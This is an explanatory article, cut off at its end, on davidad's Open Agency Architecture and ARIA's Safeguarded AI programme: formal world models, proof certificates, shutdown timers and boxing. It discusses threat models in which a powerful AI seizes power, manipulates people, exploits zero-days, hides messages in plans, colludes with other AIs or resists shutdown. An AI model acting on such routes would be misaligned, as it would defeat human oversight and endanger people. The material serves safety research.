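# davidad's Open Agency Architecture and ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

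## The original proposal and how it was meant to work

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for getting useful work out of very powerful AI without having to trust it. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes online as "davidad", published it in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People, with a great deal of AI help, would write a formal model of the world and a formal list of things that must not happen in it. A powerful AI would then look for a plan, and people would act on the plan only after a computer had checked a mathematical proof that it would cause none of those things in the model. From 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a reworked version, the £59m Safeguarded AI programme, and by March of that year Dalrymple had stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun.

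### Aim and origins

Dalrymple earned a master's degree at MIT at 16, later coordinated an attempt to simulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and co-invented Filecoin, a cryptocurrency protocol for data storage. According to his *davidad cv*, he joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 to work on metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth, if it exists. He then moved to a safety-engineering approach, which led to the OAA.

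In *AI Neorealism*, also from December 2022, Dalrymple stated his aim of finding the best strategy for building an AI system that ethically ends the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own that are worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when somebody's AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The routes to catastrophe he listed include deliberate misuse, AI systems that seize power, AIs slowly acquiring nearly all means of production, and AIs that can persuade people of anything. He assumed that, by bad luck in training, a network might turn out both capable and harmful on inputs unlike those it had trained on, and he looked for guarantees that would hold even then, rather than trying to block each route separately.

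Dalrymple thought that giving an AI the whole of human values was probably not on the critical path. In the comments on the December post, he accepted that his design might "route around the central problem" of alignment, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He wrote that he was offering a compromise because time seemed short and the theory had not advanced far enough.

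The name and the division of labour come from Eric Drexler, another Oxford researcher. In *The Open Agency Model*, he proposed a system that works more like an organisation. Several generative models draft plans on request, other models criticise and compare the drafts, and separate systems carry out bounded tasks on a schedule and a budget. Drexler was describing "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so a model of any ability could fill any of the roles. Much of the older thinking about AI risk instead concerns a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and carries out its plans.

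Dalrymple kept the separation but wanted a much stricter test of a plan: a proof, rather than Drexler's comparison of plans by diverse critics. His precedent for planning inside a model was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. People don't have to be able to read MuZero's model, but Dalrymple wanted them to understand the model in his proposal as well as they understand existing science.

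### From world model to deployment

The December post is dense. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains the plan at greater length. It divides the plan into four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the solution, and carry it out.

**Understanding the problem** begins with a world model, which is a formal, human-readable description of how a system or environment changes over time and in response to actions. AI systems called modellers would draft pieces of it from the scientific literature, at scales from quantum chemistry upward, and people would review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers would look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that would greatly surprise a human expert, since these may indicate gaps in the model.

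Let *S* be the set of states the world can be in and *A* the set of actions open to the AI. An ordinary probabilistic model assigns to each state and action one probability distribution over the next state. Dalrymple's transition model assigns a whole set of distributions:

*T* : *S* × *A* → *C*(*S*)

Here *C*(*S*) is the collection of credal sets over *S*. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, used when nobody can justify choosing a single one. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For example, if you know only that at most 25 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the credal set contains every distribution that puts the chance of drawing red between 0 and 25%. A guarantee must hold for the worst of these distributions.

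The OAA borrows these credal sets from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Much of Bayesian learning theory assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; Diffractor is Appel's pen name) argued that an AI acting in the real world cannot assume this, because the world contains the AI itself and may contain agents more complex than it. An infra-Bayesian learner learns some properties of the world, leaves the rest open, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, as if an adversary called Murphy selected the worst environment still possible. Dalrymple also adopted this worst-case rule. He left out infra-Bayesian physicalism, a more ambitious extension that deals with agents embedded in the world they reason about, because he thought policies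 built on it would fail conservative safety requirements.

Alongside the world model, people need a specification, a formal statement of which courses of events are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. AI systems called elicitors would help governments and other stakeholders express their requirements in the world model's language. Some elicitors would search for outcomes that satisfy every requirement but that people would hate. Most requirements would be prohibitions, and a few would describe the job to do.

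The whole demand then fits on one line. A policy, π, is a rule that picks the AI's next action from what it has done and observed so far. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. If *B* is the set of trajectories that the specification forbids, and δ the highest tolerable probability of ending up in *B*, the policy must satisfy

max *P*(*B*) ≤ δ

where the maximum runs over every distribution *P* that the world model allows when π is in charge.

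**Devising a plan** means finding such a policy and proving that it satisfies the inequality. Developers would train the policy inside the world model by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and a simulator would expose it to pessimistic scenarios during training. They would then use formal verification, which means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Dalrymple had in mind an automated form called model checking, in which an algorithm computes whether, or how probably, a modelled system breaks its specification.

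A successful search ends in a proof certificate, a machine-checkable argument that the system meets its specification within the world model. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check, and the plan relies heavily on this difference because it allows an untrusted AI to do the search. Dalrymple wanted search algorithms that use clever guesses to run faster but don't depend on them for correctness, so that a bad or malicious guess wastes computing time but cannot get a false proof past the checker.

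In August 2023, davidad named some kinds of certificate in *A list of core AI safety problems*. One of them, the reach-avoid supermartingale, shows how little a checker has to assume. It assigns every state of the system a non-negative number, which is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. Under the policy, the number must fall on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. A number that tends to fall is unlikely to rise a hundredfold, and by a standard inequality the system has at most a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state on its way to the goal. Finding suitable numbers for a complicated system may take extraordinary ingenuity, but a program can check them by calculating only one step ahead from each part of the state space, without following whole trajectories.

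Dalrymple wanted the checker itself to be formally verified, and the search to run inside a verified, isolated computing environment that only finished plans could leave. If several policies were available, a bargaining solver would choose one for which no alternative would make any stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

**Examining the solution** would be done by people, who would read reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide, perhaps by weighted majority, whether to go ahead. They could also examine the policy using interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. According to Kolly and Segerie, these techniques may not be essential for preventing extinction if the model checking works, but Dalrymple expected at least one stakeholder to want some interpretability.

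A top-level policy would carry out the plan, working at a high level of abstraction and handing concrete jobs, such as moving a robot arm or writing a piece of code, to narrow policies. Many separate state estimators would supply it with information about the current situation, so tampering with a few would achieve little. Every policy has a time limit. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the top level and a minute for the narrow policies, but in Dalrymple's own post the founding coalition sets the top-level limit at "some number of decades". The difference matters because a list of prohibitions that keeps people safe for a week could miss a great deal over thirty years. Kolly and Segerie themselves thought it risky to rely on a partial list for that long.

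### A worked example

This example is invented and far simpler than anything the OAA is meant for. A controller regulates the liquid level in a tank. Engineers do not know the exact chance that the tank overflows in a given hour, but they are sure it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Under the specification, the chance of any overflow during the run must not exceed 1%. If the hourly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one overflow in *n* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

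Someone who wanted a single number might take the midpoint, 0.0003. Over 24 hours that gives a risk of 0.72%, and the controller passes. With a credal set the checker must use the worst value in the range, 0.0005, which gives 1.19%. The controller fails, no certificate exists, and nobody switches it on. The engineers can then measure the tank more carefully to narrow the range, design a better controller, or ask for less. If they cut the run to 12 hours the worst case falls to 0.60% and the controller passes. (The longest whole number of hours that would pass is 20.)

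If the engineers were wrong about the range and the true hourly chance is 0.002, the 12-hour risk is 2.4%, more than twice the limit. The proof is still valid, and the checker was correct to accept it, but the guarantee doesn't apply. A credal set only covers the possibilities its makers included, and this one included rates only up to 0.0005.

### The hypotheses behind the plan

Dalrymple named four assumptions and thought that the plan would work if all of them held. Later critics disputed most of them.

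The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is the assumption that people and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that humans can still understand. It does not require science to be complete. Dalrymple expected the work to be mostly writing down what scientists already know, with some patching of gaps that an AI might exploit. He thought faster-than-human ingenuity would be needed instead for engineering, which the AI does when it searches for a plan.

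The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* concerns the specification. It holds that there is a set of features of trajectories, each scored at zero or below, that meets two conditions. Keeping every score near zero would make human survival highly probable, and doing so is feasible with technology within reach of science. Such a list would require far less than everything an idealised humanity would want, but somewhat more than "don't kill everyone". Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music.

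His candidate for the 80-decibel rule was boundaries, an idea he took from the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Critch, quoted at length in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), uses "boundary" to mean the approximate causal separation of one region from another. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence and a network firewall. The usual formal tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know their values, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. Because the definition does not mention happiness or rights, it offers some hope of expressing "do not harm people" in terms of a causal model.

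*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) collects remarks in which Dalrymple imagined a "night watchman", an AI designed to guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing else. The AI's score would be that of the worst-off citizen, counting violations of that person's boundaries and any shortfall from a basic share of natural resources. Benefits to a million people therefore could not offset an injury to one. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that a system that guards boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

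Dalrymple did not think boundaries were enough. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, he agreed that a specification would also need separate clauses for things like clean air and water. He also gave the example of a system that enforces boundaries too strictly and stops a surgeon from cutting a patient who has consented. Critch's richer notion of "boundary protocols" might represent consent, but Dalrymple did not yet see how to supply the mathematics. More than a year after the original post, the deontic hypothesis rested on a promising concept but still had no written specification.

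The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that a verified algorithm, sped up by powerful AI, could establish tight enough bounds on what a trained policy will do. It also requires the method to become practical soon enough for a sufficiently strong coalition of AI developers and governments to prefer switching to it.

The *Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis* is that developers can set up training so that a capable system does its job within a fixed period and does not lock in its own control afterwards. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this.

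If any of the four turned out false, he argued, the failure would show up before deployment and make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Model checking is the clearest example. Real systems have continuous states such as temperatures and positions, so a checker has to group them into a finite number of cells and carry ranges of probability from cell to cell. In the discussion under his August 2023 list, Dalrymple maintained that bounds computed this way can be sound in finite time. They may be too loose for any policy to be approved, in which case none is deployed. The 24-hour tank controller is a failure of this kind.

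The claim is weaker for the other hypotheses. A team will notice if it cannot write a world model, but if it writes a plausible one with the wrong range in it, it will get a valid certificate and no warning, as with the tank that overflows at 0.002 an hour. Dalrymple proposes three safeguards against this, which come before the proof and are themselves unproved: human review, the modellers that look for surprises, and credal sets wide enough to include the truth.

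### Four answers from the August 2023 list

*A list of core AI safety problems* gives Dalrymple's answers to thirteen standard difficulties. Four of them add detail about how he meant to keep a powerful planner from overreaching.

One idea is to replace the shutdown button with a shutdown timer. Researchers had struggled to design an agent that neither prevents people from pressing its off switch nor manipulates them into pressing it. With a timer, there is no human decision to manipulate, since the deadline arrives whatever the agent does. The designer makes the reward depend on when the agent shuts down. Suppose a task can earn at most 60 points in an hour, and an agent that is still running after the hour loses 1,000 points. The best policy is to finish the task and shut down within the hour. People then decide whether to start another run. The timer also weakens the motive to gather power,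 because the benefit of any power the agent acquires has to outweigh the effort of acquiring it within the hour.

Dalrymple also proposed capping the score. A planner that maximises the probability of success always has a reason to gain more control, because more control can raise that probability from 98% to 98.1%. He would therefore give the full score at some reasonable probability (his example was 98%), so that taking over the electricity grid to reach 99.9% would earn nothing extra. He wanted the score to apply to the whole trajectory, including the AI's own actions, because a score based only on the final state would allow any means of reaching it.

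Even with a cap, the easiest 98% plan could still be drastic, so Dalrymple added a penalty that grows as the world departs from the status quo, meaning the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. But this creates a perverse incentive, because if the model predicts that people will vote, travel and shop in a certain way, the planner can reduce its penalty by making sure that they do.

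Dalrymple's remedy for that is to keep the world model deliberately ignorant about human behaviour. The model would carry a very wide credal set for whatever people decide, and the planner would have to plan for the worst case in that set. A scheme to keep people on their expected path would then be of little use, because the model would contain no reliable link between what the AI does to people and what they do next. Dalrymple argued that leaving people alone would therefore be the most effective way to limit the worst-case divergence, but the list contains no definition of divergence and no proof.

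In the discussion that followed, he conceded that someone could deliberately undo this protection by including in the world model a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The search would then probably produce a policy that persuades people, and its certificate would still be valid. He classed this as misuse and proposed a political solution of effectively worldwide limits on computing power, with monitoring to enforce them.

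## Arguments for and against its feasibility

Dalrymple thought the OAA was "only about 30% likely to work in time". He gave this estimate in reply to an August 2023 comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, which raised the worry that infra-Bayesianism and boundaries were still unfinished mathematics. Dalrymple agreed, and called the OAA a research agenda with a story about how to combine the results.

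Much of the argument since then concerns a trade-off in how wide to make the credal sets. Wider sets are more likely to include the truth, which makes a guarantee more trustworthy, but they leave fewer plans that anyone can prove safe.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A person who reviewed their post around the turn of 2025 found this very implausible. The reviewer proposed a robot factory as a test, arguing that an AI that could not run one would hardly be useful. The reviewer did not believe that anyone could build and run a provably safe factory by Dalrymple's method, and also asked whether household robots, or software written by the AI, were out of scope.

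Part of the reviewer's case came from an older objection about computers. An AI could use a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the defenders, to defeat even a modest guarantee, such as that a screen correctly shows which program the computer is running. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, or whether someone would have to verify all the hardware and software. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the collider fails.

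Another commenter suggested an easier approach, in which developers penalise any action that the model cannot confidently rule out as an exploit. The model then does not need to locate the flaws, and the AI learns to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. The first commenter agreed that bounding the risk of one action is easier than proving a whole codebase free of flaws, but doubted that the result could compete with ordinary software.

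The natural sciences raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kolly and Segerie wrote that the model "only" needs to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry replied that simulating a one-nanometre cube of material could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and that such simulations still could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that roughly 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

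Dickson (2024) generalized these complaints in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about initial conditions to prove anything strong about an AI in the real world.

Dickson's argument works against attempts to prove what will happen in the world, but Dalrymple aims to prove a limit on the probability of catastrophe. In his August 2023 list, he concedes that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause one. A plan that interferes with an experiment at CERN would get no certificate if the model could not bound the danger of interfering. Dalrymple had once criticized the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also wants provable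 guarantees, on the same grounds as Dickson. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, he explains that he came to think "good enough maps" plausible, though probably only with credal sets.

This caution also rules out harmless plans. A new drug or alloy may be safe, but if its safety depends on chemistry that nobody can simulate, the model cannot be used to prove it. Dalrymple thought the most likely failure was paralysis, in which the AI does nothing. He thought some valuable jobs would still be possible, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and talk to people only from a tightly structured script. He claimed that people could probably specify such a job, but somebody would still have to model the roofs, the weather and the birds well enough to prove that the robots met the specification.

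An advocate of provable safety who had written on the subject with Ben Goldhaber replied to Dickson under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The advocate accepted most of Dickson's specific points and agreed that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected AI to become much better at mathematics within a decade. That is a good reason to expect more proofs, but it is a weaker answer to Dickson's point about initial conditions, because better mathematics does not supply missing measurements.

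Finding people who can check the model is also a problem. Experts in many fields would have to review it line by line, in a format that combines several kinds of mathematics with infra-Bayesian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie reported Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence, but hoped that friendlier software would help. If it doesn't, human review, one of the main protections against a wrong model, will be weak however good the proofs are.

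### Whether anyone can find the proof

In August 2023 another commenter doubted that model checking was feasible even in principle. COOL-MC, an existing tool, computes what a trained network would do in each situation, builds a finite model from the results and checks that model. A world model has far too many states for this. The checker can stop at a computing limit and miss some states, or it can merge similar states into cells, which makes the result depend on how well the cells were chosen.

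Dalrymple answers that merging states may leave a bound on risk loose but need not make it wrong. This answer depends on the difference between soundness and tightness. A bound is sound if the modelled risk never exceeds it, and tight if the modelled risk is not far below it.

In an invented example, a robot crosses a warehouse in ten steps, and the specification allows a 2% chance of a fall. The chance of falling at each step is 0.1% on dry floor and 5% in one wet corner, which the robot avoids. The real risk of the crossing is therefore 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the checker treats the whole floor as a single cell, it must use the worst-case 5% for every step, which gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This bound is sound, because the real risk is below 40%, but it is far too loose to meet the 2% limit, so the robot stays switched off. If the engineers split the cell into wet and dry floor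 and prove that the robot keeps to the dry part, the bound drops to about 1% and the robot can be used.

Splitting cells soon takes a lot of computation. A system with 20 variables, each divided into ten intervals, has 10^20 cells. Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well. He wanted powerful AI to search for certificates that combine several types of argument, and he wanted a compositional world model, which people assemble from parts whose interactions they understand. If the 20 variables were independent, a checker could examine them separately and would have to check only 200 cells. Real parts affect each other, so the reduction would be smaller. Dalrymple thought the framework for composing such models was "the hard part", and the part to work on first.

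A better search method helps only if a certificate exists, and none existed for the 24-hour tank run. Whether the proof is feasible therefore depends on how much the modellers know, as well as on computing power.

Defenders could point to rapid progress on smaller problems. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and advocate of provable safety, described an automated method that takes a network trained to add numbers, writes a Python program that does the same thing, and proves that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called this a toy example. It shows that a proof can cover untested cases, but addition is easy to specify and involves no model of the outside world. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of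 model checking for reinforcement-learning agents only in simple environments and were unsure whether it could scale within a few years.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

*Safety First* defends the deontic hypothesis, which is that ruling out harm is enough for safety. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised the possibility that AI-generated persuasion could drive people effectively insane, a harm that is especially difficult to rule out. To forbid it, the specification has to distinguish misleading arguments from good ones. Dai doubted that anyone could do so without first specifying human values or solving deep problems in philosophy.

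Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent AI is never allowed to make that sort of argument. The system accepts only a descriptive argument from it, that a proposed policy meets the specification when combined with the world model. People settle the moral questions earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are not smarter than humans.

This protects the people who approve the plan from a persuasive planner, but a policy with a flawless certificate may still affect what millions of other people read and believe once it is running. To prevent this, Dalrymple relied on the penalty for departing from the status quo and on the model's ignorance of human behaviour. Dai asked how he would define the departure. Almost anything useful an AI does will change the future in many small ways, so the rule has to permit those changes and still forbid propaganda. The next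 reply came from another commenter, who admitted that it did not directly answer the question.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped this plan with similar ones under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Joe Collman later raised a related concern about Dalrymple's suggestion that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance, which would rule out general-purpose chatbots at that level. Collman thought the direction plausibly useful, but answered that a malicious superintelligence might manipulate people indirectly, including by leaving things out, and that penalising complicated plans would not necessarily stop this. He also doubted that a system could help people in ways they had not considered without being able to harm them in such ways too.

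Collman objects mainly to the word "guaranteed", and some of the paper's own authors were modest about what they could deliver. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, the host reported that they see the approach as one part of a broader portfolio of defences, and added that even a best effort at the time could not ensure that nothing major would go wrong.

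Then there is the matter of whose wishes the specification should reflect. Dalrymple proposed a Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the plan that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. If *u*ᵢ is the value of a plan to person *i*, and *d*ᵢ the value of the fallback to that person, the solver maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

among plans that leave nobody below the fallback. His fallback was a "random dictator", a lottery in which one person, picked by chance, decides. A commenter objected that a few fanatics could then dominate the bargain. If they want a superintelligence to torture heretics, even a tiny chance that one of them wins the lottery is so frightening that everybody else will make large concessions to avoid it.

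Dalrymple answered that the dictator may choose only among plans that make nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence, so torture is never an option. The commenter replied that the fanatics could still block everything. If two people each feel worse off whenever a heretic's life improves, and between them they regard everyone as a heretic, no plan can improve anybody's life without making one of the two worse off. Avoiding this requires somebody to decide that certain preferences don't count, and the bargaining formula doesn't specify which ones.

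### Whether the plan only moves the problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had criticised Drexler's idea of dividing an AI into separate services. He argued that either the services would lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple quoted the passage under his own December 2022 post because he expected the same objection to the OAA.

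He agreed that one component, the one that searches for a policy, would be that intelligent, but answered that formal specifications and model checking would direct it toward the right objective. People would not have to know the searching AI's goals, but they would have to trust the world model, the specification, the checker and the box that holds the AI. A search powerful enough to find an ingenious safe plan could also find one that exploits a mistake in the model.

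Dalrymple's August 2023 list proposes securing the box by limiting the complexity of plans, so that the AI has no room to hide a large message in one. It also proposes strictly controlling access to the hardware and wiping the system if anyone tries to break in. He cited HACMS, a US military research programme, as a demonstration that software isolation can be unhackable. Drexler also persuaded him that people could make collusion between AIs very unlikely, but only with large groups of AIs and careful design. He expected two superintelligent AIs to collude if they simply debated each other.

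Dalrymple's other answer was that the plan is only a stopgap. A commenter replied that the central problem is to build a system that learns things people don't know, uses them to do something impressive, and doesn't kill anyone, not to build an AI that humanity could defer to forever. The stopgap answer does not meet that objection, since even a temporary plan to end the acute risk period would need such a system. Dalrymple's better reply is that people can check the requirements without understanding the engineering, because requirements are usually much simpler than blueprints. That reply depends on whether the model and the specification are good enough. Soares was sceptical of the technical hopes, but credited Dalrymple with a plan that might be feasible if they worked out.

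### Cost and politics

Kolly and Segerie thought the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the world model was slow to run. They thought the plan would also need AI that was already very close to human-level general intelligence. They judged that drafting the world model would take more ability than publishing at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and they expected AI to be able to improve itself once it could publish there. The laboratories would therefore have to hold back when they were most tempted to race ahead. Kolly and Segerie thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI help with alignment research, might be more realistic because it did not need AI as capable.

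Hatfield-Dodds raised the same problem of competition. He favoured using AI to write verified software, but thought it would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Tegmark would address this by making it illegal to build general AI without a quantitative safety bound, much as companies may not sell a drug without one. Such a law would have to bind every serious competitor, which requires the international agreement that the plan already needs.

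Dalrymple hoped the bargaining process itself would attract members, since governments and companies could see how they would share the benefits. This works only if leaders believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of catastrophe, and he thought many already believed this. He also expected different laboratories to be good at different components, so they could cooperate as countries did on the International Space Station. On his timetable, the laboratories would make a formal commitment by 2028, and an international consortium would follow by 2029.

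Despite their criticisms, Kolly and Segerie wanted people to work on the plan. They expected the research on world models and human preferences to be useful even if the plan failed, and thought it well suited to academics. They also thought an international project with a positive goal might attract support more easily than a slowdown, and this one dealt with misuse as well as accidents. Some supporters gave more weight to the weakness of the alternatives. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post from early 2024, called the agenda the most credible alternative to scaling up transformers, the networks behind today's language models, partly because ambitious attempts to interpret those networks seemed very unlikely to succeed.

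Others wanted to relax the demand for proof. One commenter called Dalrymple's standard "infeasible rigor" and suggested using a less precise world model and testing the AI in a variety of simulated worlds. The commenter expected this to give about 80% confidence, where Dalrymple seemed to want more than 95%. It would take less work, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate, and Dalrymple had turned to proof because he feared the situations nobody had thought of.

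### What an experiment could settle

The reviewer who proposed the robot factory also wanted small prototypes built early, and expected them to fail. Researchers could build a simple world with hidden hazards, have a capable AI search for certified plans, and see whether any useful plan passes and whether any harmful one does. By adding simulated people, they could also test whether an ignorant model makes the planner leave people alone. Failure in such a toy world would be strong evidence against the method, though success would not prove that it scales. Engineers can also measure the cost of a realistic world model and the tightness of the bounds in progressively harder cases.

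Experiments cannot settle some of the other objections. They cannot establish that a credal set contains an accurate model of the real world, because the worrying possibilities are the ones nobody has thought of. They also cannot determine which preferences a fair bargain may ignore, or what separates persuasion from manipulation. Whether the laboratories would pause is a political question, and a working prototype would give them a better reason to pause but would not guarantee that they did.

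## What ARIA kept, changed and dropped, 2024–2026

ARIA, a British public agency modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to fund a working prototype. It hires scientists and engineers as Programme Directors for fixed terms and expects them to drop work that is not succeeding. Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, changed the design before the programme began.

### The 2024 thesis

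*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, began with the limits of testing. If evaluators and red teams find no danger in a model, that gives little assurance about prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions.

His answer was the gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output act on the world only if it carries a checked safety guarantee. The workflow has five steps:

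1. Several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AIs of the day, help people write the world model and the specification. Some copies talk to scientists or extract equations from papers, and others help stakeholders discuss risks and benefits. Dalrymple would limit these copies to roughly human-level ability.
2. Each change they propose goes into a version control system, which keeps a history of every edit, and people review it there.
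3. Another copy, which might be far more capable than any human, learns to control the system in question. Its training aims to make it easy to verify as well as good at the job.
4. A further copy searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller keeps the risk below the limit.
5. A formally verified checker accepts or rejects the certificate, and only an accepted controller goes into service.

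Most of this comes from the OAA. The main difference is the size of the world model. Dalrymple now wanted models of single domains, such as an electricity grid, a supply chain, a clinical trial or a mobile phone network, instead of one model from quantum chemistry upward. They would share a language, so that a model of the grid could use an epidemic model's estimate of how a lockdown changes demand. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain.

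He also wrote that a suitable domain is one that scientists already understand, that engineers can measure, and in which small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the predictions. These criteria exclude the domains where Dickson's and the quantum chemist's objections are strongest, so success on the electricity grid would be little evidence that anyone could model biology well enough for the OAA.

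The thesis includes a sample specification, which limits the chance that the AI harms somebody whom inaction would have spared. In simplified notation:

*P*(there is a person *v* with *H*₁(*v*) and not *H*₀(*v*)) < 0.0001

*H*₁(*v*) means that *v* comes to harm with the AI in control, and *H*₀(*v*) means that *v* comes to harm if the AI does nothing. Everything else, including the weather and any equipment faults, is the same in both cases.

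The rule is strict because injuries prevented don't offset injuries caused. In an invented example, power cuts injure somebody in 3% of scenarios without the AI and in 1% with it. The controller still fails if, in 0.02% of scenarios, the AI injures a person who would otherwise have been fine. The rule also partly answers Wei Dai's question about how to define a departure from the status quo, since only changes that hurt somebody count. People still have to define "harm" for each domain.

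### Three areas and a global aim

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page puts the budget at £59m. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each one a sceptical claim to refute:

- **Tooling**, which he called "scaffolding", had to answer people who think that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would build a language, a proof checker and an interface that experts without mathematical training could use.
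- **Machine learning** had to answer the claim that certified AI could not compete economically. The test would be a controller, at first only in simulation, that came with verified bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals.
- **Applications** had to answer the claim that nobody would use such a system even if it worked. Here the goal was an organisation that ran one in its daily operations.

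The tooling would be open source, but the machine-learning work would be done at a single secure British institution. Dalrymple feared that success in that work would make AI easier to misuse, since a method for making AI satisfy any specification also works for a bad one.

Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would convince scientists around the world that AI with quantitative guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AIs within 15 years, and that it could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Competing developers could then rationally agree to use powerful AI only inside such safeguards.

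In an appendix he modelled this as a game between two developers, each choosing a safe design or a mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. He assumed that an accident has a 50% chance with mainstream AI and a 0.6% chance with the safe design. He also assumed that safe developers would have to accept ten years of reduced profits, at 16.9% of the mainstream level. The expected payoffs to one developer are then:

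| | Other developer chooses safe | Other developer chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so both agreement and an all-out race are stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. To cooperate, each developer has to trust the other to do the same, but it doesn't have to sacrifice its own interests.

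The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident estimate, not a forecast. If that chance falls below about 34% and his other figures stay the same, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. In this model, developers who believe their own methods are fairly safe would therefore have no reason to sign up.

### A looser standard of proof

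In May 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the general form of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach has three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which supplies the proof certificate. The paper also grades each component by how much assurance it offers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the paper, joined Safeguarded AI that August as its Scientific Director.

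Dalrymple revised the thesis in the same period. The August version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) provided for several academic groups to study how stakeholders should decide which risks are acceptable, and proposed joint workshops and funding with other countries. Funding for the machine-learning area became a single large award.

Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also relaxed the proof requirement. He had wanted to allow only sound bounds, but he now called the feasibility of having AI find proofs of them "uncertain" and accepted estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided the method also searches for the worst case. Such an estimate approaches the right answer as the computer does more work, but it can be too low when the computer stops.

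Simple random simulation shows the difference. If a controller has a 0.1% chance of an accident per run, a thousand simulated runs will contain no accidents about 37% of the time. The methods Dalrymple had in mind are more sophisticated, but some of their "certificates" would be records of a randomised calculation. A checker could confirm that the calculation ran as described, with random numbers from a trustworthy source, but not that the answer was at least as high as the true risk in the model. Within months of the launch, and well before any cancellation, the programme had qualified its commitment to the part of the OAA that most clearly set it apart from testing.

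### The machine-learning award

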